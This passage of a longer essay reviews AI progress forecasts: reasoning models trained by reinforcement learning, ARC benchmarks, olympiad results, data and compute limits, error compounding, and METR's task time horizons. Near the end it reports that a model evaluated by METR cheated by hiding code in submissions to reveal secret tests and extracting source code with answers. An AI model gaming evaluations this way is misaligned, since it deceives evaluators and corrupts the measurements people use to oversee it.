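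A model that copies the style of worked solutions has no particular reason to notice its own errors, because published solutions rarely contain wrong turns. Reinforcement learning changed that. DeepSeek published the method it used for R1 in January 2025. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. A right answer gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training then adjusts the parameters according to

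A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards,

which makes the steps in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones that it can sometimes solve.

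As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, checked its work and went back when an approach failed. Nobody had written rules for how it should reason, but it developed these habits because attempts that used them were right more often. An early version of R1 that learned to reason only through this training improved from 15.6 percent to more than 70 on a qualifying exam for the US olympiad team.

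OpenAI had announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the same exam, GPT-4o averaged 12 percent, while o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem and 83 percent when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as it spent longer on each question. Developers could therefore use extra computation to answer a question instead of to train a larger model, much as Deep Blue had played better by looking further ahead.

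### Who saw it coming

In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt made a careful forecast of the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later, and both results were well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement, including larger models and better written-out reasoning, and most of them happened, but the list left out training on more data. On MMLU, almost all of the gain came from scaling rather than new methods. When the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) was settled in January 2025, the best MATH score was 94.8 percent.

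These forecasters did well by adding up small improvements, and they were looking only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close too. It is harder to find anyone who predicted the whole sequence from written-out steps to olympiad gold, though both pieces were visible in game research. In 2021 Andy Jones measured how programs for the board game Hex could make up for less training with more search during play. AlphaGo had already used the other piece, reinforcement learning. Tournament participants who thought a breakthrough was necessary could count reasoning models as one, but it would be a breakthrough within deep learning, which several of them had ruled out.

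### o3 and three versions of ARC

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's test, announced the results of a second reasoning model, o3. It solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, which was above the foundation's grand prize target of 85 percent. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had solved 18 percent.

The foundation first estimated that o3 cost about $20 a puzzle at the cheaper setting and $3,000 or more at the expensive one, but later raised those estimates to about $200 and $30,000. Chollet had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The price isn't directly relevant under his 2019 definition of intelligence, which takes account of experience but not money, though it does suggest that o3 was searching through far more possibilities than a person does. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice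 puzzles. A cheaper version it released in April 2025 solved about half of the test puzzles.

Chollet was right that something was missing, since scaling alone had raised the ARC score by only about five points in four years and the score jumped when training changed. It is less clear whether he was right about the remedy. He had expected a solution to combine neural networks with a search through possible programs, and after o3 was announced, he suggested that it was in effect doing such a search by trying out different chains of written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply, as a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Either way, nobody had to build the separate search component Chollet had in mind, so in the terms used for the other cases, he identified the right obstacle but a different remedy overcame it.

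The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that changes with the context. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two tries, but the average person solved only about 60 percent of the puzzles they attempted. Ordinary language models scored zero, and reasoning models scored a few percent. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent at a cost of about $14 per puzzle.

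ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. Those scores are so low partly because the benchmark squares the ratio of the moves a person needs to the moves the model needs. A model that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets 1 percent for it, not 10. The March 2026 scores are also a poor guide to what models could do by that December, given how quickly models mastered the second version.

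Critics accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts by issuing a harder test whenever machines pass the last one. The defense is that he never treated a pass as proof of general intelligence. In the December 2024 announcement, he wrote that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, new versions are necessary because a single fixed test can't show that no such tasks remain.

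This defense works better for the third version than for the second. ARC-AGI-2 was not especially easy for ordinary people, and models learned to solve it through more of the same kind of training, so it mostly showed that o3's ability had limits. ARC-AGI-3 does measure something models still lack, but not what the earlier versions tested. Exploring an unknown game takes curiosity about the controls and a memory of what has already failed, neither of which matters in a puzzle that shows all its evidence at once, so a model's failure on ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence that the critics of 2022 were right about reasoning.

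Commercial video games give a rough check on ARC-AGI-3. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scored its own January forecasts in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June without special training for the game. It took about 50 hours, which is close to what a ten-year-old would need. In Slay the Spire, a card game that involves more strategy, AI agents won 6 of 10 games at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, even with software built to help them. But they probably had less practice than a person would get.

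### From olympiad problems to open research questions

An olympiad problem requires a proof that can run to several pages. The organizers write new problems every year, so contestants can't have seen them. In 2024 two DeepMind systems came within a point of a gold medal. The systems resembled the hybrids that Marcus had recommended, because one combined a language model with a symbolic geometry program and the other wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days to find.

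A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. According to OpenAI's announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI also emphasized that no simple program can check a long proof, so it had gone beyond training on easily checked answers. Scientific American reported that these were the sort of problems that AI systems had "failed at spectacularly" until that year.

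Both gold-level systems failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that people learned little from the medals because models available that spring already had most of the necessary ability. That is a reasonable view for someone who had tested those models, but forecasters in 2022 had put the chance of this result at a few percent. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems solved every problem at the 2026 olympiad, scoring 42 out of 42. By that August, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

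Neural networks have now answered open questions, whose answers were not in their training data. People who think the networks only repeat what they have seen have to explain this. They can still call the answers recombinations of known techniques, but that description fits a great deal of human mathematics equally well.

### What the skeptics can still argue

One objection is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but doesn't give it new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues supported this in 2025 by letting models try each problem many times. Models trained to reason did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given hundreds. Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability, since a model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over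 99 percent, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

This argument is convincing about where those models' abilities came from, but less convincing as evidence of a limit. Someone with 256 different answers to a hard problem still has to find the right one, and raising the chance of a correct answer from 2 percent to 80 percent turns a useless tool into a useful one. The difference is even larger for a proof with many steps. Yue and colleagues also studied models from early 2025, and developers have since used far more computation for reinforcement learning.

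Marcus has not conceded the argument about symbols. In a July 2025 essay, he claimed that reasoning models had vindicated hybrid AI because they do better when they can write and run computer code, which is traditional symbol manipulation. The answers that AI agents found to open research questions in 2026 could support the same case, since symbolic programs checked them. Tools like these clearly help, but in 2022 Marcus wrote that reasoning itself would very likely need symbols, and the models that won gold in 2025 had no tools. Marcus seems to have been right that making language models larger would not be enough, but mostly wrong about what else they needed.

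Every result described here began with a question that people had already posed, so doubt remains about problems that nobody has stated yet. In June 2026, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems 24 hours to prove research results that people had already proved, in eight pages or fewer, but not published. The group tested only proofs and had no concrete proposal for measuring whether a machine can come up with an interesting conjecture or a useful definition, which mathematicians often value more than a proof.

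## Running out of data, computing power and electricity

Nobody knows how to measure how close a machine is to inventing a useful mathematical definition. Shortages of text, chips and electricity are easier to forecast, at least in principle, because people can measure how much exists, how much AI developers use and how fast that use is growing, then estimate roughly when supplies will run short. Several forecasters did this between 2020 and 2024, and readers can now check much of what they wrote.

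### When the text would run out

Language models learn from text that people have written, and in 2022 developers were enlarging their training sets much faster than people were writing new text. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the two rates in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper for Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI. They focused mainly on high-quality text, meaning text that has passed some filter, such as editing for a book or correction by other contributors for a Wikipedia article.

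The largest training set in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words. The record was doubling every 15.8 months, which is 69 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words and assumed it would grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, like the world economy. With those figures,

years left = ln(9 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(1.69 ÷ 1.045) ≈ 3.1,

so the text would run out in late 2025. The paper used ranges instead of single numbers, along with a second projection based on computing budgets, and arrived at "likely before 2026". Lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

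The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the stock of text, so this kind of forecast is less sensitive to errors in that estimate than it might seem. If the true stock had been ten times larger, the date would have moved by less than five years. But the calculation can't determine which text is good enough to use or how often a model can use it, and Villalobos and colleagues turned out to be wrong about both.

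Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, the revised version, moved the date to 2028. By then another group had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do. Since there is far more web text, this raised the estimate of the usable stock fivefold. A separate experiment showed that a model can go through the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The new total was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word.)

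The revision also worked out how much text a model needs. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. For a fixed amount of computation C, the best results come from using about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give the number of tokens:

D = √(20 · C ÷ 6)

A tenfold increase in computation therefore needs only about three times as much text. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected somebody to reach in 2028, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of text.

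Developers often depart from that ratio on purpose, training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers. If they depart from the ratio by a factor of 5, the text runs out in 2027, and by a factor of 100, in 2025. Meta had already departed from it by a factor of 10 with one version of its Llama 3 model. The date therefore depended partly on a business decision, which forecasters could not predict by counting web pages.

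### What developers did about it

Neither version of the paper predicted that progress would stop when the text ran out. The first listed ways the forecast could fail, including the use of synthetic data, which is training material written by AI systems. The second said some remedy of this kind would probably work, because developers were spending far more on computing than on data and could shift money to data once it became scarce.

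Paying people to write enough new text was impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But when researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the results became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text helped, and synthetic data worked best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems takes this further, since a model generates its own practice material by attempting them.

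For a while, the data shortage seemed to have arrived. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference audience that "we have but one internet" and that pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, would end as people knew it. Two years later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which let outsiders check the claim. These losses measure how badly the models predict text before any reinforcement learning.

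The losses did stop falling for a time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the same loss, 0.279, for three successive Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI measures loss on different text, so its numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's, but they show a similar pause:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a combined index of benchmarks |
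|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The last column shows why the pause didn't hold AI back. Models with almost identical losses became much more capable because developers had moved their effort to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3, although it was better at predicting text. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both.

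Then the losses began to fall again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of saved-up research at once.

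If gw is right, engineering trouble caused the pause of 2024 and 2025 more than a lack of text did. A real shortage should also have made losses harder to reduce in 2026, but they fell fastest that year. This evidence is limited because OpenAI measures its loss on its own computer code, and a model could get better at code while good prose was running short. Even so, it is hard to find any slowdown in overall progress that a shortage of text would explain.

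Villalobos and colleagues did fairly well, because they said what would have to change and developers changed it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who expected a lack of data to block general AI did worse. So far, it has not blocked progress on work done on a screen. Robot hands do still lack training data, but counting the words on the internet could not have revealed that.

### Biological anchors

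Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential forecast that treated computing power as the main limit. In her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors", she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford it.

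Cotra took her benchmarks from biology. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds before a person turns 32. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the course of evolution had done about 10⁴¹. She gave these two figures little weight and relied mostly on estimates in between, for which she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and extrapolated from existing networks how much training it would need. She projected the price of computation, developers' spending and the improvement of algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050.

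In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the whole approach a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The low anchor partly supports him. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, some twenty times what a brain does in 32 years, and GPT-4 was not transformative. But Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5 percent, and she was right that scaling up neural networks would take AI a very long way, which many of her contemporaries doubted.

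The later diagnosis that has caught on is narrower than Yudkowsky's. It holds that Cotra got one number badly wrong, the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such progress means better software reaches the same capability with less computation. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. She had very little to go on, as the main study available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, covered image recognition. It found a halving every 16 months, which she adjusted towards slower progress. Later estimates of the rate for language models are much higher. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about 2.5-fold a year, and in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and another team put it at about sixfold.

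A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run was ten billion times (10¹⁰) too small for transformative AI, and that the computation in the largest run doubles every year. If algorithms improve by a factor a each year, the gap closes after

T = 10 ÷ (log₁₀ 2 + log₁₀ a) years.

The size of the gap and the yearly doubling are invented, and only a changes from row to row.

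| Rate of algorithmic progress | a | T | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years, within Cotra's range | 1.3 | 23.7 years | 2044 |
| Halving every 16 months, from Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 19.0 years | 2039 |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 2.5 | 14.3 years | 2034 |
| Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate | 6 | 9.3 years | 2029 |

One input that hardly anyone had measured in 2020 can change the forecast by fifteen years. Using the only available study's estimate without adjustment would have accounted for only five of those years.

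Some readers suspect that the date was chosen before the inputs. They think the 2050s was about as early as a respectable funder could publish in 2020, and that if the rate of algorithmic progress had been higher, some other input would have been set lower to compensate. They point out that when Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, she gave several reasons, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. That is suggestive, but having only a single study about image recognition is enough to explain why someone underestimated how fast language models would improve, though social pressure could have played a part too.

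The simplified calculation is also flawed because it treats algorithms and computation as separate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷. Developers get the full benefit of an improvement like this only when they use it at a large scale. If computation stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow down too, so a forecaster can't safely multiply the two rates and extend both for decades.

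### Power, chips, data and latency

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), another Epoch AI team, led by Jaime Sevilla, separately estimated four limits on how large a training run could physically be by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run possible in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
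| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the electricity limit. A chip of the kind developers used in 2024 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so a one-gigawatt site can run about 700,000 of them. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100 days of training comes to 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. More efficient chips would raise that total several-fold by 2030.

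Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A network has to finish processing one batch of examples and adjust its parameters before it can start on the next, and a signal takes time to pass through the layers and between the chips. Larger models take longer to process each batch. Past some size, a training run can't finish in a reasonable number of months, however many chips the developer buys.

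Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They thought electricity and chips would be the first limits. They said chip production was limited at the time by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the production of the high-bandwidth memory itself.

In late 2026, delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment all slow the building of data centers. In some places, planned projects need far more power than the local grid can supply, and demand from AI has made memory scarce enough to raise the prices of phones and computers. It is hard to say which shortage is the most limiting, because a developer needs all of these inputs at once. A finished chip is useless without memory, or at a site still waiting for a power line.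 No known training run is anywhere near the latency limit.

The 2024 study therefore correctly identified the supply bottlenecks. Its prediction for 2030 is still untested, and it is unclear whether anyone will want a training run that large.

### How little computation some leading models used

Sevilla and colleagues projected that the computation used in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4 in 2023, that implies about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by 2026. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶. Many of these took far less, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

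Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and that those may be the ones that matter for the trend. However, backslashN notes that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the total doesn't leave out a second, larger amount.

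Kaplan explains this by saying that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. His claim fits Ho and colleagues' estimate but is stronger. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as they estimate, and computation grows four- or fivefold, the two contribute about equally, with algorithms slightly ahead. Algorithms dominate only if computation per model grows more slowly. If it only doubled each year, algorithms would account for about 70 percent of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Anthropic's figures suggest that something like this happened there. Ho and colleagues studied the industry from outside, using benchmark scores, while Kaplan knows the company's actual totals but has released few of them.

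The small totals also cast doubt on the old fear that text would run out. At 10²⁶ operations, Villalobos and colleagues' formula gives about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the stock of text they estimated in 2024. Even a model trained with 10 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters would need only about 58 trillion. Better algorithms postponed the data shortage as a side effect, because a developer who needs less computation for a given ability also needs less text.

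Memory and electricity are in short supply even though leading models need little of either. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also use it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning. They need much more to serve their customers. Physical limits constrain this total use well before they constrain the size of any single training run, which is what Cotra and Epoch AI forecast.

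### Whether counting made the forecasts better

Forecasts about inputs were easier to correct than those about common sense or reasoning. Villalobos and colleagues could say within two years which of their numbers had been wrong and by how much, but nobody could do that for Dreyfus's "computers of an entirely different sort".

Forecasters were also more accurate about the supply of data, computing power and electricity than about the amount needed. Their estimates of the available text, chips and power were usually within a factor of ten or so, an error that moves the date by a few years. But no one could calculate how much computation a given ability requires. Cotra's anchors for this requirement spanned 17 orders of magnitude, and the requirement kept shrinking as researchers improved their methods. Forecasting it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, just as forecasting common sense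 does.

Publishing the forecasts may have made some of them fail. Anyone who read the 2022 paper could see a shortage of text coming, and developers had several years and plenty of money to prepare for it. They can also respond to a shortage of electricity, but more slowly, because a new transmission line often takes many years to build, while researchers can change a training method in months.

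## Errors that add up over long tasks

Yann LeCun, who had said that no text could teach a model what happens when you push a table, also named an obstacle that he thought no amount of training could remove. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In posts that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of Japanese notes, reproduces, LeCun defined e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

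P = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Training can make e smaller, LeCun wrote, but can't eliminate the problem. The remedy he proposed was a model that is just as fluent but doesn't build its text token by token. According to PPC Land, he repeated the argument at a New York University seminar, where he presented a design of this kind as the better path.

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step task has a 37 percent chance of coming out right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Writing a large program takes far more steps than that, so if LeCun was right, language models would never complete long tasks.

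### The assumption that errors are permanent

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired. With an error in 1 percent of steps, it gives a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step task. If the system notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to about 90 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Errors are still independent and just as frequent, so most of the pessimism comes from assuming that none are repaired.

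The definition of e is easy to misread, because strictly it counts only the errors that a model never recovers from. If a model writes a wrong line, notices the mistake and replaces it, the text still ends in a correct answer, so the wrong line doesn't count toward e. Unrecovered errors may be far rarer than ordinary mistakes, though the formula doesn't show how rare. To get a million tokens right 90 percent of the time, a model would need an unrecovered error rate of about one in ten million, which is demanding but not impossible. Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if a model with recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's algebra is still correct but describes a different system from the one people use.

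Errors may also be spread unevenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of tokens carry most of the risk. If only 10 tokens in 100 involve a real decision, and each of those has a 1 percent chance of error, the whole text is right about 90 percent of the time. LeCun partly conceded the point in a 2024 interview, calling independence a strong assumption (discussed in Sawtell-Rickson, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, 2025).

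Repair postpones the decline but doesn't abolish it. At 1,000 steps, the system that repairs nine errors in ten is back to 37 percent. But the same arithmetic also gives a reason for optimism, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing gets repaired, the longest task that a system completes with probability s has

H = ln s ÷ ln p

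steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes it useful for tasks ten times as long, though the same gain on a benchmark of short questions looks like the end of progress.

Early results on how often models repair their own errors were discouraging. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct themselves without outside help. The weakest, GPT-3.5, got 66 percent of the answers right at first and fixed 26.8 percent of its errors. The strongest got 94 percent right but fixed only 16.7 percent of its errors, perhaps because the few it made were deeper. If that pattern continued, better models would be worse at repair but would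 still end up with more right answers. If neither of these two models changed any right answers to wrong ones, the weakest would end at 75 percent and the strongest at 95.

*LEAD* (2026) found that accuracy still drops quickly on puzzles with long chains of simple steps, even when the plan is obvious, and that splitting the task into parts was necessary to keep models on track. But most useful agents (language models that can take actions, such as running programs) don't have to find their errors by reasoning alone. A coding agent, for example, can run its program and read the error message. Reinforcement learning also taught reasoning models to check their work, as DeepSeek found with R1.

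### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

Testing LeCun's formula on real work would require counting the steps in a task like fixing a bug, and people would count them differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of tasks by human working time, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times.

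METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, the same kind that Frey and Osborne used for occupations. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P(t) is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person the time t. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not LeCun's error rate.) The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 10 hours and β were 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be about two hours and the 99 percent horizon about three minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

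A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's data also provide a good test of LeCun's picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If errors occurred at a steady rate, it should have succeeded about half the time at every task of roughly that length, and six times out of six on only about one task in 64. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depended much more on what a task required than on chance errors along the way.

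### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50 percent horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR's fit as of October 2026, models since 2023 | 129 days | 7-fold |
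| November 2026, new set of tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR has revised its figures several times. In January 2026, it introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). In March, it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

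METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If all the timings were twice as long as they should be, all the horizons would be too, but they would still double at the same rate. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

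Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than those that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So some of the early growth was easy to achieve, but that can't explain why growth sped up later.

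### Why METR distrusts its longest measurements

METR can only locate a model's horizon if it has tasks that the model fails. By February 2026 it was running out of them, and METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that people should take the warning about "extremely noisy" results literally, according to Understanding AI. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive, and METR had done it for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

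Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the answer. The 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

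In November METR published a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human completion times in the new set are also estimates.

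### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters since the summer of 2025. It also surveys members of the public. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

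Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The panel also forecast when an AI system would first reach eight hours.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
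| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

The forecasts for 2026 seem to follow the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, a doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours on December 31, exactly the experts' median. The 129-day doubling time gives 5.9 hours. The forecasts of when the record would pass eight hours are harder to explain. Even at the old pace, that would happen in the autumn of 2027, so the median expert seems to have expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. Some experts may have had an obstacle in mind, or they may have distrusted a curve that had risen so fast.

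The forecast for 2026 is hard to judge. Metavert noted in October that METR had published no 80 percent horizon for any newer leading model. Estimates that extend METR's chart using other benchmarks put the 80 percent horizons of recent OpenAI and Google models at roughly six to nine hours. If those estimates are right, the panel's medians for 2026 were much too low, and AI has reached or nearly reached an eight-hour horizon about four years before the experts' median date.

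### AI 2027's list of gaps

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the difference between benchmarks and real work more seriously than most. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

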